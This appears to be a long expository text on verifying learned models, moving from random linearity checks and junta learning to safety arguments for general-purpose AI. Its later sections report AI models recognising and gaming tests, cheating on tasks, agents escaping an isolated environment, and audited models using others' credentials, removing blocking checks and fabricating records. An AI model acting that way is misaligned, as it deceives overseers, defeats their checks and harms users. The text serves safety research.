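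The guarantee holds only if the original model did not depend on the sampled problems, so it would not strictly apply if those problems were in the pretraining data. Zhu and colleagues also exclude environments that change between training and use, such as live online tools.

If new problems are available, testing on them is simpler and gives a better guarantee. For a model chosen without reference to the test set, the term with C disappears. With ten thousand new problems, the lower bound on true accuracy is then 1.2 percentage points below the measured accuracy at 95% confidence, for a model of any size. The compression bounds are useful when no data can be set aside for testing, and as evidence that training found a short rule instead of memorising answers.

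### Random checks of a law

Testing a law such as f(uv) = f(u) + f(v) on many pairs does not prove that it holds for the remaining pairs. But for some laws, a random check supports a guarantee for every input.

Let f be a program that takes strings of n bits and returns one bit. We write x + y for the sum of two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The program is linear if

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y.

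A function f from bit strings to single bits is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, where addition is bitwise modulo 2. The linear functions are exactly the parities of the bits in some fixed set of positions. In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proposed picking x and y at random and checking this equation. If the check fails with probability ε, then f agrees with some linear function on at least a fraction 1 − ε of all inputs.

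Later work gave a short proof. For each linear function ℓ, let a_ℓ be the share of inputs on which f agrees with ℓ minus the share on which it disagrees. By two standard identities, the squares of the a_ℓ add up to 1, and the probability of passing the check is ½ + ½·(the sum of the cubes of the a_ℓ). The sum of the cubes is at most the largest a_ℓ times the sum of the squares, so it is at most the largest a_ℓ. If the closest linear function disagrees with f on a share d of the inputs, the largest a_ℓ is 1 − 2d. The probability of passing is therefore at most 1 − d, so d is at most ε.

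So far this is only a statement about most inputs. To get the answer for a particular x, we don't run f on x. Instead we pick a random string r and calculate

f(x + r) + f(r).

If f agrees with ℓ at both x + r and r, then f(x + r) + f(r) = ℓ(x + r) + ℓ(r) = ℓ(x). Both r and x + r are uniformly random strings, so f differs from ℓ at each with probability at most ε. The sum is therefore wrong with probability at most 2ε for every x, including those where f itself is wrong. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld call this self-correction.

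The combination lock from the section on automata computes parity except on inputs that begin with a secret string of 100 bits. With self-correction, it computes parity correctly even on those inputs, except with probability 2^−99. The distribution of inputs in use no longer matters, because the program runs only on uniformly random strings.

Suppose the inputs have 1,000 bits and f passes 300 random checks. By the 3/n rule, ε is below 1% with 95% confidence. One self-corrected answer is then wrong with probability at most 2%, and a majority vote over eleven choices of r is wrong with probability below 3 in 100 million. We must still identify the linear function that f is close to. The 1,000 strings with a single 1 generate all the others, so we compare the self-corrected answers on these strings with the correct values. If they all match, the corrected program computes the target on all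 2^1000 inputs, up to the stated error probabilities. The whole procedure takes about 23,000 runs.

This method needs a law that relates any input to random ones. Addition and multiplication of numbers of a fixed size have such laws, but nobody knows how to answer a particular medical question by combining the answers to random questions. The method also doesn't provide length generalisation, because there is no uniform distribution over strings of all lengths.

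### When a small error rate has to be zero

A random sample can also identify a function exactly if the functions in the class are far enough apart. Suppose any two different functions in H differ on at least a share γ of the inputs. A wrong function then has an error rate of at least γ, so the proof of the finite-class bound rules out every wrong function with

N ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / γ.

Any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. There are 2^1000 linear functions on 1,000 bits, and each random example rules out a given wrong one with probability ½. So 1,007 examples determine the function everywhere with 99% confidence. A general class of the same size required about 70,000 examples just to reach an error rate of 1%. Servedio notes that the linear function is also easy to find, because the examples form a system of linear equations.

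The class described at the beginning, in which each faulty function misbehaves on only one input, is the other extreme. Its γ is a single input's share, so testing random examples is no better than testing every input.

Functions with few relevant variables are an intermediate case. Suppose the output depends on only k of the n input bits, but nobody knows which ones. Two such functions together depend on at most 2k bits, so if they differ at all, they differ on at least a fraction γ = 2^−2k of the inputs. For k = 3 and n = 1,000, γ = 1/64 and ln|H| is at most 26, so about 2,000 random examples are enough to determine the function on all 2^1000 inputs with 99% confidence.

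The difficulty is computing time. Trying every set of k variables takes about n^k steps. According to *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025), the best known methods for uniformly random examples take about n^(0.6k), which is still about 10^18 steps for n = 1,000 and k = 10. The problem is much easier if the learner can choose its inputs, as in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (2017). Given two inputs with different outputs, the learner can change half of the bits in which they differ and check whether the output changes, which shows which half contains a relevant bit. Repeating this on the half that does finds a relevant bit among 1,000 in about ten queries.

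*Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008) describes how a learner that has identified the k relevant variables can determine the function once every combination of their values has appeared. Eight relevant bits have 256 combinations, and about 2,600 random examples contain all of them with 99% probability.

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) turns this idea into a training method for neural networks. One algorithm estimates each bit's influence, the share of inputs on which flipping that bit changes the output. It keeps the most influential bits, fits a logical formula that uses only those bits, and repeats this on the remaining errors. A second algorithm converts the result into a ReLU network that computes exactly the same function on all binary inputs.

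They prove that the algorithm selects the right bits if the influence estimates are accurate and the influences are far enough apart. For the function itself, they prove only a bound on the error rate, proportional to √(m·(2^S + S·ln(eB/S) + ln(m/δ))/T). Here B is the number of input bits, S is the number of relevant bits, m is the maximum number of rounds and T is the number of examples.

If the selected bits were right and the error rate were below 2^−S, the learned function would match the target on every input, because two different functions of the same S bits differ on at least a 2^−S share of inputs. But the bound shrinks too slowly to guarantee such a low error rate in practice. For B = 20, S = 8 and a single round, it would require about 18 million examples even if its constant were 1, and there are only about a million possible inputs.

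The experiments came much closer than that. With 15 input bits, 8 of them relevant, and 1,000 examples, the method averaged 99.3% accuracy, compared with 72.7% for an ordinary ReLU network of the same depth and width. The remaining 0.7% is about what one would expect, because 1,000 examples leave about five of the 256 combinations of the relevant bits unseen, and a guess on those is right half the time.

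The result depends on allowing enough variables in each round. With 4,000 examples but a limit of six variables per round, the method reached 83.8%, while the ordinary network reached 100.0%.

### Sample size and length together

To test how a transformer behaves on longer inputs, a tester needs enough strings, and the strings must be long enough. A lemma by Henry and colleagues gives a length C such that agreement on all strings of length up to C implies agreement on every string. Their main theorem requires agreement only on N random strings of length up to K, and it bounds the error rate on random strings of any greater length.

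The proof uses the lemma's automaton, which tracks the difference between the trained transformer and the target and changes state at most C times. Until it reaches a final state, at least one of the s letters in the alphabet changes its state, so a random letter does so with probability at least 1/s. Let a(K) be the probability of at least C successes in K independent attempts, each with success probability 1/s. At least a fraction a(K) of the disagreements that would ever appear on longer and longer random strings have appeared by length K. The error rate on longer strings therefore can't be much more than 1/a(K) times the error rate on the training lengths.

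Combining this with a bound of the finite-class kind, Henry and colleagues obtain

error rate ≤ (s/(s − 1)) · B / (N·a(K)),

where B depends on the size and precision of the networks and on δ. The factor s/(s − 1) allows for training strings shorter than K.

If K is less than C, a(K) is zero and no number of examples gives a guarantee. When K is just above C, the number of examples needed is very large, but it falls quickly as K grows. The table shows this for two letters and C = 10, giving the number of examples as a multiple of the number needed for very long strings.

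| Training length K | Examples required |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 52 |
| 15 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 1.02 |

Increasing the length from 10 to 20 reduces the requirement about 600-fold, and a further increase to 30 reduces it by less than half. If the total number of training letters is fixed, the error bound is still about 300 times smaller at length 20 than at length 10. For C = 66, the value in the earlier example with two letters, increasing the length from 66 to 132 reduces the requirement by a factor of about 4 × 10^19.

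These numbers of examples are sufficient, but a particular task may need fewer. However, Henry and colleagues construct tasks on which the expected error is at least a constant divided by N·a(K), so the benefit of longer strings is not just a product of the proof. The formula applies to strings of uniformly random letters, and they extend it to some other distributions that produce informative strings often enough.

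The analysis also covers a learner that tries random weights until it finds a network that fits the data. A simple target is easy to find this way because many settings of a large network's weights compute it. For this learner, B grows in proportion to the large network's width times the target's width, rather than the square of the large network's width. This learner may be closer to what gradient descent does, but the result has not been proved for gradient descent.

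### Should learning aim for exactness?

In the 2025 position paper *Beyond Statistical Learning*, András György and colleagues argue that AI research on reasoning tasks should aim for exact learning, which means designing algorithms to be correct on all inputs. They point out that leading models still failed on easy deductive problems. They blame statistical training, because it rewards good performance on a distribution of problems, while sound deduction requires a rule to work every time.

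A system with a low average error can still be unreliable over long chains of reasoning. If each step is right with probability 99% and errors are independent, all the steps in a 100-step chain are right only 37% of the time. A low average error also gives little protection against an opponent who searches for inputs on which the system fails.

Many uses don't need exactness. A spam filter that errs once in a thousand emails is useful, and nobody could define spam exactly anyway. Errors can also be harmless if answers are easy to check. For example, a system that finds valid proofs only half the time can work well with a program that rejects the invalid ones.

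Cai and colleagues trained their addition network in the usual way, and it turned out to be right on every input, so the claim that statistical training is to blame for failures seems too strong. Statistical training doesn't provide evidence that a network is exact. In this case, that evidence came from the network's structure and a separate check. The failures that György and colleagues cite are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may not share them. Their argument is most convincing for tasks with a precise target, where one error does serious harm and nobody checks the output.

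### Failures too rare to sample

Random sampling is impractical for failures that happen once in a billion inputs, because the 3/n rule would require billions of samples. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied how to estimate such probabilities with far fewer runs, given the model's weights and a precisely defined input distribution.

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare failure by drawing inputs that are likely to cause it and then correcting for the bias. Suppose a system receives six random digits and fails only on 777777, so the failure probability is one in a million. If a tester instead draws each digit so that it is a 7 half the time, one draw in 64 produces the failure on average. The tester then counts each failure as 64 millionths of a failure, because 777777 is 64 millionths as likely in the original distribution. On average the estimate is exactly one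 in a million, and a thousand draws are enough for a rough value.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs. If the right answer's lead over the wrong one is normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the lead is negative about three times in ten million. The tester can estimate this failure rate without seeing a failure, but the estimate assumes that the distribution keeps the same shape far beyond the observed values.

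Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on transformers with one to four layers. They counted it as a failure when the model's top choice for the next token was a particular rare token, which happened with a probability between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. They obtained the true probabilities from about four billion random samples and allowed each method about 65,000 runs. Both approaches did better than plain sampling with the same number of runs, and importance sampling did best.

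These methods produce estimates without a guaranteed error limit. The algorithm by Boetius and colleagues, described in the previous section, gives guaranteed bounds on a failure probability, but for much smaller networks.

Erik Jones and colleagues applied a different kind of extrapolation to full-size language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimated, for each query in a set, the probability that the model responds with some harmful behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows regularly with the number of queries, so they could predict the highest probability in a much larger set. Their forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. At that ratio, a million test queries could support a forecast for a billion queries in use, if the trend continues and the queries come from the same distribution.

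All of these methods can miss a hidden trigger. For the combination lock, a search for bad inputs gets no feedback until all 100 digits are right, and the lock's outputs on ordinary inputs show no trend towards failure.

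## Safety arguments for general-purpose AI systems

A general-purpose AI system, such as a language model that writes code and operates other software, has no reference function that defines its correct outputs. Safety arguments therefore usually concern whether the system meets a specification, such as never taking certain harmful actions. A system is called aligned if it behaves as its developers intend.

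### Arbitrary systems and systems built from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, assume that the specification is already written as a program, the judge, which takes a request and an answer and returns true or false. They ask whether a verifier could decide from any AI system's code whether the judge would approve all the system's answers. Rice's theorem rules this out, because it states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

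No verifier can determine, for every system, whether a judge would approve all its answers. Suppose the judge forbids only the answer DELETE. For any program M, we can build a system that responds to a request of n characters by running M for n steps, then answers DELETE if M has stopped by then and OK otherwise. The judge approves all this system's answers exactly when M never stops, so a verifier for all systems could decide whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

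Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems that always halt, and claim that this makes alignment decidable. But the system in the example always halts, and its alignment is still undecidable because requests can have any length. A fixed limit on the number of steps makes alignment decidable because it also limits how much of a request the system can read. If the system reads at most L bits, 2^L tests are enough to decide whether it is aligned. For a request of 100 characters at eight bits each, that is more than 10^240 tests.

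However, a developer doesn't need a method that works for arbitrary systems. Melo and colleagues propose starting with finitely many components and operations that have been proved safe, and building everything else from them. Every system built this way is then safe by structural induction. This approach avoids the theorem about arbitrary systems, but it requires a proof that joining safe parts always gives a safe whole.

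### Which properties survive composition

Suppose an assistant must never publish the contents of a private file. One component reads private files and returns their contents to the program that called it, but cannot publish anything. Another publishes whatever text it receives, but cannot open files. Neither component can leak a file by itself, so each meets the specification. But if a developer passes the first component's output to the second, the combined system publishes the file and violates the specification. The same can happen when a developer gives a tested language model a new tool.

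Some properties of individual steps, such as halting, do carry over to finite sequences of steps. If each step halts, the whole sequence halts, so a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes. A loop of such steps may run forever, as Melo and colleagues point out. A language model produces one token at a time until it produces an end marker, which it isn't guaranteed to do. Developers therefore stop the model after a fixed number of tokens. An agent, which is a program that calls the model repeatedly, adds an outer loop that needs its own limit.

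Inductive invariants, such as an account balance that no operation can make negative, also hold through loops if the operations run one at a time.

A limit on the final output holds if the last component enforces it. Melo and colleagues suggest a filter that runs the judge on each answer and replaces any rejected answer with a fixed one that the judge approves. This works for any model that halts, and the proof requires no knowledge of the model's weights. But the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and a judge that examines one answer at a time might approve every step of a harmful plan.

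We can preserve confidentiality by requiring more of each component. We label every connection as private or public, and require each component's public outputs to depend only on its public inputs. The file reader's output is then private and the publisher's input is public, so we cannot connect them. If the components are deterministic and always finish, and the connections form no loops, induction along the connections proves that the whole system's public outputs depend only on its public inputs. Assume-guarantee contracts similarly let us prove other properties of a system from properties of its components. The confidentiality rule is very restrictive for a language model, though, because any word the model writes after reading a private file might depend on that file and must therefore be treated as private.

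### From safe inputs to dangerous ones

Developers of general-purpose systems mostly train a large model rather than build a system from proven parts. They test the model and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to new situations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses this reliance in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, for example by escaping human control. An input is safe if misbehaviour on it could not cause a catastrophe.

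Testing can only use safe inputs, because trying a dangerous one means taking the risk that the test is meant to rule out. If the AI seizes control during such a test, its developers can't correct the mistake and try again. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Because the base set deliberately leaves out dangerous inputs, it is not a random sample of the inputs the system receives in use, and a rule like 3/n gives no limit on the failure rate on the dangerous inputs.

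Carlsmith lists five things that make the problem harder:

- People may be unable to judge whether an AI's behaviour is good, even on safe inputs.
- Training may fail to produce the behaviour they want.
- Some situations are unavailable for testing, such as a world in which somebody has cured cancer.
- The AI may be trying to mislead its testers.
- Its internal reasoning may be hard to understand.

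More capable systems also have fewer safe inputs. For example, an AI that can break into most computers has dangerous options on almost any network.

His plan is to get an AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, make sure it is not faking, work out how its behaviour carries over to dangerous inputs, and give it instructions that forbid seizing power. He considers ruling out faking the hardest step, because an AI that is waiting for an opportunity tries to behave just like a safe one. Testers could offer it a fake opportunity, but a clever enough AI might recognise the fake. If they train the AI until they no longer detect deception, they may only have taught it to hide it better.

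Carlsmith also gives reasons for hope. An AI only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not on every conceivable input. People are often justifiably confident about situations they have never tested, such as whether a close friend would kill them if given the chance. Researchers can also run far more experiments on an AI than on any human, and other AI systems can help. Each generation of AI only has to be safe enough to help with the next one. His later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, adds that an AI doesn't have to share human goals for the long term, as long as it reliably rejects opportunities to go rogue.

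Researchers can also practise on other changes of situation. In Carlsmith's example, developers train an AI not to press a button that would give it more computing power and help with many tasks. They want to know whether it will still leave the button alone when it meets a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, but they have no access to Dolphins fans. They can leave fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of the training data, then test how the AI behaves with them. If it never presses the button, and it isn't trying to mislead anyone, it will very probably behave the same way with Dolphins fans.

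This inductive inference is good because Dolphins fans are much like Jets fans. A real opportunity to take power may not be much like anything in the safe tests, and Carlsmith doubts that researchers can ever completely avoid this extrapolation. His proposed science of generalisation could make the inference much more reliable, but the inference would become a proof only if someone also established a rule connecting the safe inputs to the dangerous ones.

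### Whether models can tell tests from use

To behave well just for a test, an AI must be able to recognise one, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, then asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, choosing questions to bring out that model's ability to recognise tests. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test.

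The reported AUROC is the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random transcript of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best. With an AUROC of 0.89, some cut-off score must flag at least 53 percentage points more of the tests than of the real conversations. A model that acted on such a score could behave very differently in the two settings.

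The transcripts can distort these results. The identity of the model that produced a transcript of real use accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, and all the models rated transcripts from Claude models as more realistic. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues partly correct for this. Their benchmark also measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about this unprompted or acts on it.

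Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, comes closer to measuring that. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model internally treated a situation as a test and let this influence a choice. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Cheema criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how much better or worse this made the model behave.

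A small independent experiment suggests that the effect can be large. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that offered an easy way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

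OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction when it compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, its programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases but only 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

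The models' success depended most on what they inferred the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data. The test cases could be matched to real ones only approximately.

Since the difference can go either way, a developer can't treat test results as a best case or a worst case. The problem also affects Chinese models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that their evaluation awareness rose within a few months from near zero to close to that of US models.

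### What the impossibility theorems prove

Several recent works claim that testing or verification can never establish that an AI is safe. Their theorems mostly concern all systems in some large class, and often imply little about a particular system that was designed to be checked.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), also known as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, considers models that can respond to clues about whether they are being tested. In one illustration, an agent has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava and a bridge. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in use. An agent that always avoids the lava passes every test, and so does one that avoids it only when it detects guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Santos-Grueiro also showed that such models can exist by training a small language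 model to comply when the prompt clearly indicated an evaluation and to behave differently otherwise.

One theorem states that finite tests cannot tell apart systems that can detect when they are being tested. It assumes that the class contains two systems that agree on every tested interaction and differ elsewhere, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. The theorem restates underdetermination for these systems, and Santos-Grueiro says it is not a universal impossibility result. If a class has a known determining set, the assumption is false once the tests cover that set.

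A second result is more informative. Let I be the number of bits of information that the context gives a model about whether it is in a test, if tests and real use are equally likely. Then the frequency of any action can differ between tests and use by at most

√(2I).

With I = 0.01, the difference is at most 14 percentage points. This suggests that removing the clues would make tests more trustworthy. But keeping the difference below one in a million would require I to be below about 5 × 10^−13, and failing to find a clue doesn't prove that none exists. Dangerous inputs also offer real power that safe tests do not, which may itself be a clue.

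In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that no set of rules backed by checkable evidence can approve every safe program and no unsafe one, even when a gatekeeper can read each program's code before deciding whether to run it. A program counts as safe if it never performs some forbidden action, such as opening a safe. Suppose a program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. Running a program will eventually reveal any violation, but no general method can confirm that there will never be one.

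Two other requirements are that the program's published output never depends on a secret and that the program eventually answers every request. No general method can confirm that a program meets either requirement, or that it violates either one. A time limit makes all these questions decidable, but for some programs a checker that is always right needs almost the whole time limit.

But a gatekeeper doesn't have to approve every safe program. It can refuse the Goldbach program and approve only programs that cannot access the command that opens the safe. This rule excludes some harmless programs but admits no unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle characterises when a checkable list can contain everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from specially constructed programs, not typical ones.

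Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, express the same asymmetry in logic. "This program has no exploit" is a claim about every possible input, while "this statement has a proof" can be established with a single proof, which a computer can check. If no algorithm can decide which programs have an exploit, any search that always stops will miss exploits in infinitely many programs. Kang and Kim prove that a better method of guessing, such as a more capable AI, doesn't remove this limit.

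Kang and Kim use the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face to illustrate that a search that finds no weaknesses does not generally prove that there are none. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment in which its agents were running, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown weaknesses. Kang and Kim also state that if a computable bound on the search is known, such as Moore's bound for automata, finding nothing within that bound does prove that there is nothing to find.

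*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims more than its theorem proves. The complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan proves that, for large enough n, no fixed proof system can prove that any particular record both complies with a policy and has complexity above n. Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all complex records that comply, but certifying that a record complies does not require proving that it is complex.

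This doesn't follow, because the difficulty is in proving that the record is complex. Suppose each record consists of a camera image and a car's speed, and the policy is that the speed never exceeds 50. A simple program can check this for every record, however complex the image is.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, ask whether anyone can predict how many mistakes a model will make when it answers a forbidden request. They treat the model's answer as a series of predictions about which tokens belong to a safe response. The Littlestone dimension of a class of responses is the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes in the worst case. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this number to within a constant factor for every class. They argue that attackers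 face the same obstacle, so unpredictability could also protect a model.

Both conclusions are weaker for a particular model. The exact dimension may be hard to calculate, but it can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of responses in the class, so for a million safe responses it is at most 19. This limit applies to the best possible learner, though, and a trained model may do much worse. An attacker can also try many prompts without calculating the dimension.

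Testing is also limited because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, two models can differ only on inputs that no one could feasibly find.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes designing AI systems so that their safety can be proved. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification. When a full proof isn't feasible, the guarantee can instead be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

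Suppose an AI controls the heating in a chemical plant, and the temperature must stay below 90 degrees. A separate device cuts off the heating when the temperature reaches 80. If the temperature never rises by more than 2 degrees a minute, and the cut-off takes effect within 4 minutes, the temperature can't exceed 88. The proof holds whatever the AI does, even if it recognises tests or tries to deceive people. The undecidability theorems don't rule out such a proof, because the engineers chose a design they could prove safe.

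Dalrymple and colleagues argue that society already expects this kind of guarantee for aircraft and nuclear power plants. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Testing has worked less well for AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. The guarantee also comes with a proof that others can audit, so nobody has to trust the system or person that wrote it.

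Critics such as Andrew Dickson object to both the specifications and the physical models. The plant's specification is a single number, but "cause no harm to people" has no agreed mathematical definition. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general. Their definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that matter for safety. These include the effects of an AI-designed medicine on every patient's body, and what people do after reading an AI's advice. Nobody has a model that predicts these effects reliably.

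Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a specification can define harm for a particular setting, and that a guarantee can use several specifications or world models when nobody is sure which is right. A world model can also be deliberately pessimistic. In the plant, engineers could assume a rise of 2 degrees a minute even if they have never measured more than 1. A pessimistic model of medicine would be much less useful, because it would have to allow for serious harm from almost any new drug.

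These replies are convincing for systems with a limited task and well-understood physics, but much less so for a general-purpose assistant, because its effects depend on what people do with its answers. A guarantee could still cover some aspects of the assistant, such as which files it can open or which commands it can run.

Proofs may be getting easier to produce. Kang and Kim report that in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that Lean can check. If AI systems can also write proofs about software, verification could take much less work. But easier proofs would not provide a definition of harm or a model of how people respond to advice.

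Instead of such proofs, OpenAI's December 2026 account of how it assesses alignment describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which AI agents search for failures. The company wants to know how models behave "across far more situations than we can ever test", according to the account as quoted in РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. Infobae reports that the audits found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user.
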